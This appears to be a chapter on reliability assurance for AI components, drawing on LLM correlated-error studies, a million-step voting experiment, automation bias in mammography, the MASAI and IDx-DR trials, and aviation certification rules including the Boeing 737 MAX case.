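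### Models that give the same wrong answer

The obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how much this helps in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used several hundred models' recorded answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by Hugging Face. When two models both got a question wrong, the researchers checked whether they had picked the same wrong answer.

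| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since both people and models are likely to pick a wrong option that looks right. Random choice is therefore a weak baseline. The reason for the agreement doesn't matter, though, to a developer who wants to use one model to check another.

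Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. Accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. So a developer who picks the two best models available, from different suppliers, may get a pair that shares more of its mistakes than a weaker pair would. In the most extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, and an independent reviewer would have had no reason to suspect one from the product descriptions.

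A checker that answers each question itself and flags any difference from the component's answer misses an error only when both give the same wrong answer. The residual error rate therefore depends on how often the checker is wrong on questions the component gets wrong, and on how often the two agree when both are wrong. If the checker is wrong on 10% of the questions the component gets wrong, and picks at random among three wrong options, it misses about 3% of the component's errors. If it is wrong on half of them and gives the component's answer in 60% of those cases, it misses 30%. The leaderboard figures cover only agreement when both are wrong, so an assessor has to measure how often the checker is wrong on the component's errors for the pair of models in question.

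Kim and colleagues also tested models as graders. Each grader gave weaker models too high a score, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It gave stronger models too low a score, because it could not recognise right answers to questions it got wrong itself. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring this bias against known answers, separately for each pair of grader and model.

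### A million steps without an error

By contrast, error correction succeeded in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), where a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that try to write out the whole solution in one go start to fail at around six disks.

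Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to the model for each move. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. For every move, the system kept asking until one answer had three more votes than any other. If a call is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers are the same, the vote picks the right answer with probability

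$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

where k is the required lead. Suppose a call is wrong once in 1,000 times. Without a vote, the chance of getting through a million moves is practically zero. With a lead of two votes it is about 35%, and with a lead of three about 99.9%, since the vote then goes wrong only once in a billion moves. The extra votes are fairly cheap. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a task a thousand times as long needs a lead of four or five, not thousands of votes.

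Several conditions made this possible. Every prompt contained a strategy, so the model did not have to find one. The puzzle splits into small moves of the same kind, and each needs very little information about earlier moves. Each move has one right answer in a fixed format, so a simple program can count the votes. Meyerson and colleagues could also measure the model's error rate on sample moves in advance, because they knew the right answers. An airline's refund agent would meet few of these conditions.

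The last condition is that errors must be almost independent from one call to the next. More precisely, the right answer must be the most likely one on every move. If the model gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on some move, that answer would win the vote 77% of the time. One such move in the million would probably be enough to ruin the solution, and extra votes would make the wrong answer more likely to win.

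Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running the model twice on the same 10,000 sample moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times. This is limited evidence that errors are independent. At 1 error in 1,000, each run would contain about ten errors, and even if the second run had a 10% chance of repeating each of them, there would be no overlap about a third of the time. The full run did show shared errors. When the system accepted long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two at most expected from independent errors. One move took 18 rounds of voting.

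To reduce these shared errors, the system discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens (fragments of words) or in the wrong format, and asked again. About 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones. The discarded answers were rare, so removing them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that this may have been critical to the result.

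One perfect run supports only a modest claim about reliability. By the failure-free rule, one success in one attempt gives 95% confidence only that the system would succeed more than 5% of the time. The much stronger expectation of success comes from the formula, which depends on the assumption about independence.

The calls also had no access to each other's answers. In systems where models debate before they decide, one model can persuade the others to accept its mistake. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which fits the million-step result into a general theory of agent networks, excludes open debate from its model because the messages are persuasive and sometimes confidently wrong.

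### Letting the component decline to answer

Discarding a suspicious answer is a simple form of abstention, in which a component withholds answers that are likely to be wrong. The million-step system could ask the model again at little cost. Most systems instead escalate the case to a person, usually when the component's confidence does not exceed a set threshold. The share of cases the component handles itself is its coverage.

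Take an airline's refund agent that gets 90% of 10,000 requests right and reports its confidence in each answer. Of the 5,000 answers it gives with 99% confidence, 50 are wrong. It gives another 2,000 with 95% confidence (100 wrong), 2,000 with 85% (300 wrong) and 1,000 with 45% (550 wrong). These confidence figures are perfectly calibrated, and a higher threshold buys a lower error rate with less coverage:

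| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Requests passed to staff | Error rate on the requests it handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 10% |
| 80% | 90% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 90% | 70% | 3,000 | 2.1% |
| 98% | 50% | 5,000 | 1% |

The last column leaves out mistakes by staff, which also count toward the residual error rate. Staff get the harder requests, so their error rate on these may be higher than usual. If they get 2% of 5,000 escalated requests wrong, that adds 100 errors to the agent's 50, for a residual rate of 1.5%.

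This arrangement can still work with a poorly calibrated agent if the agent ranks requests correctly by confidence. Suppose it reports 99.9% where it should report 99%, and 99% where it should report 85%. The airline can measure the error rate at each level and move the threshold. If the ranking is random, no threshold helps. The agent would get 10% of its requests wrong however many it handled, and staff could take over half the requests without lowering the error rate on the rest. The most accurate agent in the Princeton tests came close to random ranking, with a discrimination score barely above guessing.

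A change in the inputs can do even more damage. Suppose the airline introduces a new refund rule that applies to 10% of requests, and the agent keeps applying the old one with 99% confidence. At the strictest threshold, the agent would now handle 5,500 of 10,000 requests and get 1,045 of them wrong, raising its error rate from 1% to 19%. It would escalate none of the new mistakes to staff. The test results from before the change would still look excellent, and escalations would fall slightly, which the airline might take for a good sign.

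An assurance case that relies on a confidence threshold needs a test of that threshold. The testers have to choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the error rate on another, because a threshold chosen for its good result on one set owes part of that result to luck. Only the cases above the threshold count toward the error rate. If the agent handles half of all requests, a claim of fewer than 1 error in 1,000 handled requests requires about 6,000 test requests, with no mistakes on the 3,000 that the agent handles. The claim holds only for the mix of requests in the test, so the assurance case also needs a way to detect changes such as a new rule. For example, staff could check a random sample of confident answers every week.

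### Reviewers who see the machine's answer

When a case reaches a person, the value of the review depends on whether that person would notice a mistake. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this tendency in radiologists.

Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that was supposedly from a new AI system. The supplied ratings were all correct for the first ten cases, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

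| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these ratings right. If the pharmacist in the hospital example corrected 45.5% of the flagged errors instead of 80%, 618 errors per million would remain instead of 328. At 19.8%, 834 would remain, so the checker and the pharmacist together would remove a sixth of the errors.

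These percentages do not show what a hospital should expect. The experiment used no AI system, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out. It measured how readers respond to advice they believe comes from one. The advice was wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than a useful product would be. Diagnostic Imaging reports that Dratsch and colleagues did not measure how the radiologists read without suggestions. Correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column, so part of the drop may reflect the loss of that help rather than harm from wrong suggestions. Still, a fall of 37 to 60 percentage points is too large to dismiss.

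Later experiments found the same effect with other kinds of wrong advice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one experiment in which the AI wrongly indicated that certain cancers were not there. The readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that they spent less time looking at the cancers.

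Experience may protect people against AI errors better in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, once with AI findings and once without. In the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI's findings but only 23% with them. The very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. With only 30 readings per group, the study could easily have missed an effect on the very experienced readers.

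In an assurance case, automation bias is a common-cause failure between the component and its reviewer. The component's wrong answer causes the reviewer's error, so an assessor can't use the reviewer's error rate from unaided work for r. The developer has to measure r with the real display, on cases where the component is wrong. Dratsch's experiment also suggests a weakness in tests where the system is mostly right, because radiologists who nearly always agree with it look competent whether or not they would catch its mistakes.

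### The MASAI trial

A randomised trial can measure the combined outcome of people and AI working together without estimating each factor separately. The largest such trial in breast cancer screening is Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Most women screened have no cancer, so the second reading takes a lot of work for a small gain. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis which found that the second reader detects an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women.

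The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. In both groups, the second reader could see the first reader's assessment, as is usual in that region, so the two readings were not independent.

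The AI score thus determined which examinations got a second reader. Only 7.2% of the examinations in the AI group had a score of 10, but Lång and colleagues report that in earlier studies of the same version, 87% to 90% of the cancers detected by screening had that score. In terms of the residual-error formula, the second reader covered 7% of the cases but perhaps nearly 90% of the cancers that a reader was likely to find. Only 45% of the cancers that screening had missed had a score of 10.

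Some of the trial's rules may have limited automation bias, though the radiologists always knew the risk score. The system could also mark suspicious spots on examinations with scores of 8 or more, but the radiologists had to read the images before turning on the marks. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone. The AI software failed on 342 examinations, and two radiologists read these in the ordinary way, so software failures led to more checking.

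Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, published the detection results:

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |

The radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the number of false alarms hardly changed. They were told to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that the radiologists did much to keep false alarms low. It at least shows that they did not simply accept positive flags. The detection figures don't show whether low scores made them less attentive, because nobody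 yet knew which cancers they had missed.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. This number comes close to a direct count of residual errors, although some of the cancers were not yet visible at the screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

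The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers, a margin they chose with the saved work in mind. The result narrowly meets that criterion, since the upper limit of the confidence interval is 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93 in the control group. The count is correct, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance. The confidence interval is consistent with anything from about 33 fewer interval cancers than in the control group to about 17 more.

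Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but doctors diagnosed only 11 fewer in the following two years (interval cancers). If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms in that time, the two numbers should have been close. Many of them would probably have gone unnoticed until the next screening round or later, and a few might never have caused harm. The number of interval cancers can't show how much the women gained from earlier diagnosis.

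MASAI tested one version of one AI system, on pictures from one manufacturer's machines, with 16 radiologists at a single Swedish centre. It used AI both to choose the number of readers and to mark suspicious spots, and cannot separate the effects of the two. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two trials that combined people and machines differently: ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists and the detection rate hardly changed (a ratio of 1.04), and a Korean study in which AI assisted a single reader. The review calculates a combined result for the three but advises readers not to use it, because the trials addressed different questions. A hospital that wants to rely on MASAI's figures would have to use the same software and follow the same rules about who reads which pictures, and in what order.

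## Aviation: numerical targets for systems, development rules for software

Women in both groups of the MASAI trial developed dozens of interval cancers, so the researchers could measure how often screening failed. Aviation authorities have to judge failures so rare that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type. They set a numerical target for each kind of failure, but engineers can calculate a probability only for failures that happen at a measurable rate, which in practice means hardware failures. For software, including software that can move an airliner's controls, the authorities rely on rules about how developers write and check it.

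### The severity scale

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies large aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in Europe. Each has a rule numbered 25.1309 on aircraft systems, and the two are very similar. Both start from the failure condition, which is a state of the aircraft such as "all flight displays blank", whatever combination of faults produced it. The worse its effect, the rarer it has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the usual figures:

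| Severity | Effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller margins, much more work, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

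These are averages over a typical flight. For a system that matters only during landing, such an average would understate the risk, because it would include hours of cruising when the system isn't needed. For such a failure condition, the manufacturer calculates the probability per flight and treats the flight as if it had lasted one hour.

### Where one in a billion came from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British authorities put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one in 10 million hours. Checking the sum over every possible hazard was impractical, so the authorities assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

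$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

The JAA's *AMJ 25.1309*, guidance from the European body that preceded EASA, says that the figure of one hundred was an arbitrary assumption. The FAA defends the number on the grounds that aircraft designed with these figures and the accompanying design rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

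The numerical limit is less strict than it sounds for a popular airliner. Suppose 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, or 300 million hours in all. A single failure condition at the limit has a 26% chance of occurring during the life of that fleet. With 100 such conditions, the manufacturer should expect about 30 accidents. The FAA's definition in words is stricter, because it says the condition should not be anticipated in the whole life of the type. A manufacturer can't rely on the calculation alone if experience shows that the failure occurs.

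### From the target to the parts

Engineers use fault trees to divide the one-in-a-billion target further. If a catastrophic condition requires both a main pump and its backup to fail, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup has already failed unnoticed on an earlier flight, the main pump can be allowed to fail about once in a million hours. If the main pump fails ten times as often, the backup must be ten times less likely to be broken, which the manufacturer might achieve with an automatic check before each flight.

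The failure rates come from records of similar parts. The FAA acknowledges that such data are usually imprecise, so it accepts a calculated result up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion.

Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, even if the part involved fails only once in a trillion hours. The FAA makes narrow exceptions, such as for failures that any experienced engineer would agree are physically unrealistic. It also counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The manufacturer should bear that burden, given how often Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed together. Failures of two neural networks trained on the same pictures would count as one until the manufacturer showed that they were independent.

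Safety assessments do not assign pilots a failure rate, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. When an assessment relies on the pilots, the manufacturer has to verify that the aircraft gives a warning, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time. If specialists agree that the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the assessment may assume that the pilots respond correctly. This amounts to setting r, the share of flagged errors that get a correct response, to 1 in the formula for the residual error rate.

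### Software gets a level instead of a rate

Aviation authorities set no target failure probability for software, unlike the nuclear engineers at Sizewell B. The FAA uses probabilities only for hazards that are "statistically controllable", and relies on development assurance where a system is too complex to test exhaustively. Development assurance is planned, documented work to find errors in the requirements, design and code. Developers do more of this work where an error could do more harm.

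The main document for software is DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011. The safety assessment first establishes the worst effect the software could have, which determines the software's level. The developer then has to meet a list of objectives, some of them "with independence", meaning that the person who checks a piece of work did not produce it. The checker can work for the same company, so this requirement is weaker than independence from the developer.

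| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |

Level E, for software that cannot affect safety, has no objectives. According to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant who uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

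At Level D, the developer must show that the software's high-level requirements correctly reflect what the aircraft needs from it, and that the finished program meets them. Level C adds detailed requirements between the high-level ones and the code, so that reviewers can trace each part of the program to a reason it exists.

The tests also become more thorough. Suppose a program deploys the wing spoilers, which slow the aircraft after landing, if the wheels are turning and the aircraft's weight is on them. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make the decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition can change the decision by itself. This takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one true.

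### Do the objectives establish a failure rate?

One reason to rely on development rules for software is that no manufacturer has enough time to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing. Reviews and traced requirements can find errors that random testing would almost never trigger. They also produce records that an authority can inspect before the aircraft flies. DO-178C lets developers propose other ways of meeting an objective.

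The objection to these development rules is that they don't yield a probability of failure. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, from a company that sells testing tools, lists a failure rate beside each software level. The rate for Level A is the target for the failure condition that the software could cause, though it is easily misread as a property of the software itself. A catastrophic condition (Level A) has to be 100 times rarer than a hazardous one (Level B). Level A has two more objectives than Level B and requires 12 more to be checked independently. DO-178C contains no evidence that this extra work makes software 100 times less likely to fail.

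In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018), working at NASA for the FAA, tried to write out the argument behind DO-178C as an assurance case. They kept as close as they could to the document's own wording. In their version, Levels B and A differ only in confidence. Level A gives more reason to believe that the software is correct, but the argument includes no claim about how often it fails.

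For most steps, they could find no stated reason why a group of objectives was enough. Rather than invent one, they wrote in their assurance case only that meeting the objectives is sufficient. They also found that the whole argument depends on a separate safety process that finds the hazards and on correct system requirements, both of which come from outside DO-178C. If the requirements are wrong, a developer can meet every objective and still deliver a program that does the wrong thing.

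Defenders of the practice cite the in-service safety record of computerised airliners, which Strigini also acknowledged. This record is good evidence that the practice as a whole works, but it doesn't show that the software meets the numerical target. If a fleet flew 300 million hours without a catastrophe caused by software, the failure-free rule would support a rate of such catastrophes below about 1 in 100 million hours, with 95% confidence. That bound is ten times weaker than the target for a single failure condition, and it holds only if the software stayed the same throughout.

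The record also doesn't show how much of the safety came from the objectives, because those aircraft had backup systems and pilots who could step in, and were designed under a rule against single failures. A manufacturer who keeps all of these and writes software in the same way can reasonably expect a similar record, but that expectation becomes much weaker if any of these conditions changes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

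Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. A flight-control function called MCAS reacted by repeatedly moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, which pushed the nose down. MCAS worked as Boeing had designed it, so the errors were in the earlier steps of the safety argument.

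The first failure was in matching the hazard to its target. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, reports that Boeing classified unintended operation of MCAS in normal flight as major, so the applicable limit was 1 in 100,000 hours instead of 1 in a billion. Boeing had pilots try the failure in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the false sensor reading, which in the real flights also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude.

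The classification depended on an unsupported side claim about how pilots would respond. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee reported in 2019 that the flight manuals and training contained no guidance on MCAS, which made a correct response harder. Years earlier, EASA had noted in guidance published with *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* that manufacturers had sometimes kept designs known to be prone to crew error on the grounds that training or procedures would compensate.

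MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, so it lacked the redundancy that should have kept a broken part from causing an accident. The rule against single failures did not prevent this design, because the rule covers only catastrophic conditions and Boeing had classified this failure condition as major. The Indonesian investigators concluded that, under the mistaken assumptions about pilots, relying on one sensor met all the certification requirements. The wrong classification had thus weakened two safeguards that seemed to be separate.

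The evidence also no longer matched the version of MCAS being certified. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of this change but key certification engineers did not.

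Independent review might have caught any of these errors. The FAA may delegate approvals to authorised employees of the manufacturer, and it had delegated much of the work on the MAX to Boeing employees. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), concluded that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS, and was not involved enough, to assess Boeing's certification work on it independently. The panel also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

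The US Congress responded with a law in 2020, and the FAA revised its guidance on rule 25.1309 partly to implement it. Manufacturers should now clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times. When they rely on the crew, they should also consider what happens if the pilots react late or not at all. The FAA still assigns no probability to either case.

### Why learned components fit badly

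Aviation's rules provide a calculation for random hardware failures and a list of objectives for systematic software errors. Neither suits a learned component. It fails systematically, like other software, but its developers expect it to be wrong some of the time.

Some camera systems are designed to find the runway in poor visibility. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives this kind of perception as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. An engineer can easily write the high-level requirement, "detect the runway from three kilometres", but cannot refine it into detailed requirements for each of a neural network's millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network instead learns what a runway looks like from thousands of labelled pictures. Those pictures serve as the detailed requirements,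 so if none of them show snow-covered runways, the requirements have a gap that no reviewer will find by reading documents.

Tracing the code to its specification doesn't help either. A reviewer can do this for the program that multiplies and adds the weights, but no individual weight has a reason that the reviewer could check. Coverage tests also become uninformative, because a network runs nearly the same instructions on every picture. A few pictures may run all its code but show almost nothing about how it handles the rest.

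DO-178C also requires developers to show that a program is robust, partly by testing it with abnormal inputs. In ordinary software, the developer can specify a response to a missing or impossible value. But an image unlike any in a neural network's training data may look like a valid input, and the network will still return an answer, possibly with high confidence.

SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019, and two years later it published a statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021). Warwick reports in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the committee found existing standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems.

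### What the authorities propose

EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, with three months for comments. It sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says it aims to maintain the current level of safety while meeting the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal prepares for AI that assists a person and AI that works with a person as part of a team. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to complete the work.

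Starting with assistance and teamwork is cautious because a person can still overrule the machine, but it makes safety depend on that person noticing when the machine is wrong. That assumption failed in the 737 MAX, and the radiologists in Dratsch's study often failed to notice the machine's errors. EASA's slides from November 2025 place over-reliance on AI under its human-factors requirements, so an applicant should have to address it as part of the design.

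EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) had set out the technical requirements in more detail. The applicant defines the conditions in which the component will operate, shows that the data cover them completely and in representative proportions, and keeps the test data separate from the training data. In service, the system has to monitor whether its inputs still fall within those conditions. For the runway detector, the conditions might include the type of runway, the weather, the height of the sun and the angle of approach.

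The applicant also has to put a limit on the generalisation error, the gap between a component's performance on the data it has seen and on new data. One standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives such a limit for a separate test set. With confidence C, the true error rate λ is at most

$$\lambda \le \hat{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-C}}{2n}}$$

where λ̂ is the error rate in the test and n is the number of independent test inputs. For 100,000 pictures and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.4 percentage points. If the detector made no errors at all, the failure-free rule would give a much better limit of 3 in 100,000. Both limits assume that the test pictures match the operational profile, which is why EASA's requirements on data and monitoring matter as much as the bound.

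Even 3 in 100,000 is far above one in a billion. If the detector's error could contribute to a catastrophe on landing, other safeguards could fail in no more than about 1 in 30,000 of the cases where the detector was wrong. Fog could cause both the camera and the pilots to fail, so the applicant could not simply multiply their separate failure rates. For now, testing supports the use of learned components much better in roles where the effect of an error is classed as minor or major, or where an independent system can keep the aircraft safe without them.

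SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard for these components, designated ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It is meant to give developers an accepted process for machine learning, as DO-178C does for ordinary software. In August 2025, slides from the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* listed the end of 2026. The draft focuses on models that developers train in advance and then freeze.

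The FAA drew the same boundary in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which separates "learned" AI, whose behaviour is fixed before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. If a component adapted on every flight, its earlier test results would keep going out of date, and the authorities would need a way to keep approving it as it changed. The roadmap is a work plan without detailed requirements for data or generalisation. It recommends starting with uses where errors do little harm and moving to more critical ones as experience accumulates.

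## Medicine: clinical trials, risk control and approval for a stated use

Medicine has no general counterpart to aviation's fixed limits on failure. Regulators ask how often a device errs in the patients who will use it, and whether those patients are better off with it. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised an AI system that reads medical images without a doctor having to check the results, although it misses about one in eight of the people it should identify.

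### Two error rates, and the people tested

Medical researchers separately report a test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) because the two kinds of error do different harm. A missed case may go untreated, while a false alarm usually leads to a second examination and some worry for the patient.

Neither figure tells a patient how likely a positive result is to be wrong. That also depends on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease. Suppose a clinic gives 10,000 people a test with 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

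| Prevalence | Sick people flagged | Sick people missed | Healthy people flagged | Share of positive results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 2,088 | 312 | 760 | 27% |
| 5% | 435 | 65 | 950 | 69% |
| 1% | 87 | 13 | 990 | 92% |

Prevalence is part of the operational profile. The overall error rate is nearly the same in the first row (10.7%) and the last (10.0%), so a developer who reported only that rate would hide the change that matters most to anyone with a positive result.

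Sensitivity can also change with the patients, because advanced disease is usually easier to detect than early disease. The same test will look more sensitive in a hospital with many severe cases than in a family doctor's office.

### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It can lead to blindness, but doctors can treat it if they find it early. In the United States, fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend. IDx-DR is meant to screen the others at their family doctor's office. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software reports within seconds whether it has detected "more than mild" retinopathy.

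Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system on adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. They enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care practices between January and July 2017. The staff who took the pictures had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took a second, wider set of pictures and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's results.

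The company that makes IDx-DR funded the trial. To keep the company from adjusting the software or looking at early results, a contractor locked the software before the trial began and held all the data until the end. The evidence therefore applies to that locked version of the software.

Eight people did not complete the procedures, and another 40 had no complete grading from the specialist centre. The other 852 divide as follows:

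| Specialist centre's grading | Flagged by IDx-DR | Cleared by IDx-DR | No result (poor pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 10 |
| Mild or none | 65 | 556 | 23 |

Among the 819 people with a result, the researchers estimated sensitivity at 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity at 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The specificity estimate is slightly higher than the raw 556 out of 621 (89.5%) because it corrects for a change in recruitment. Midway through the trial, as the protocol allowed, the researchers began seeking out people with high blood sugar to make sure they had enough cases of eye disease. By the paper's counts, 32% of those recruits had the disease, compared with 19% of the other participants.

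The researchers discussed the thresholds with the FDA and fixed them in advance at 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. They report that the system exceeded both, but for sensitivity only the estimate exceeded the threshold. The trial formally tested and rejected the hypotheses that sensitivity was below 75% and specificity below 77.5%. In an assurance case, these data could support a claim that sensitivity is above 81%, but not that it is above 85%, with the usual confidence. Supporting the 85% claim at the same observed rate would have taken about 750 participants with the disease instead of 198.

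The 40 people without a complete grading could also have changed the result. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed the software was wrong about all of them, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, still above the 75% they had to rule out.

Most of the cases IDx-DR missed were less serious. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed a threat to their sight, and 136 of the other 160 people with the disease (85%).

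An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory data set, so the miss rate was about four times as high in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several reasons. The reference pictures showed more than twice as much of the retina as the software could see, newly trained staff took worse pictures than professionals, and the trial's patients were less strictly selected. None of these is a change in the software, and a developer with only the laboratory score could not have calculated their combined effect.

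### From a trial result to a permitted use

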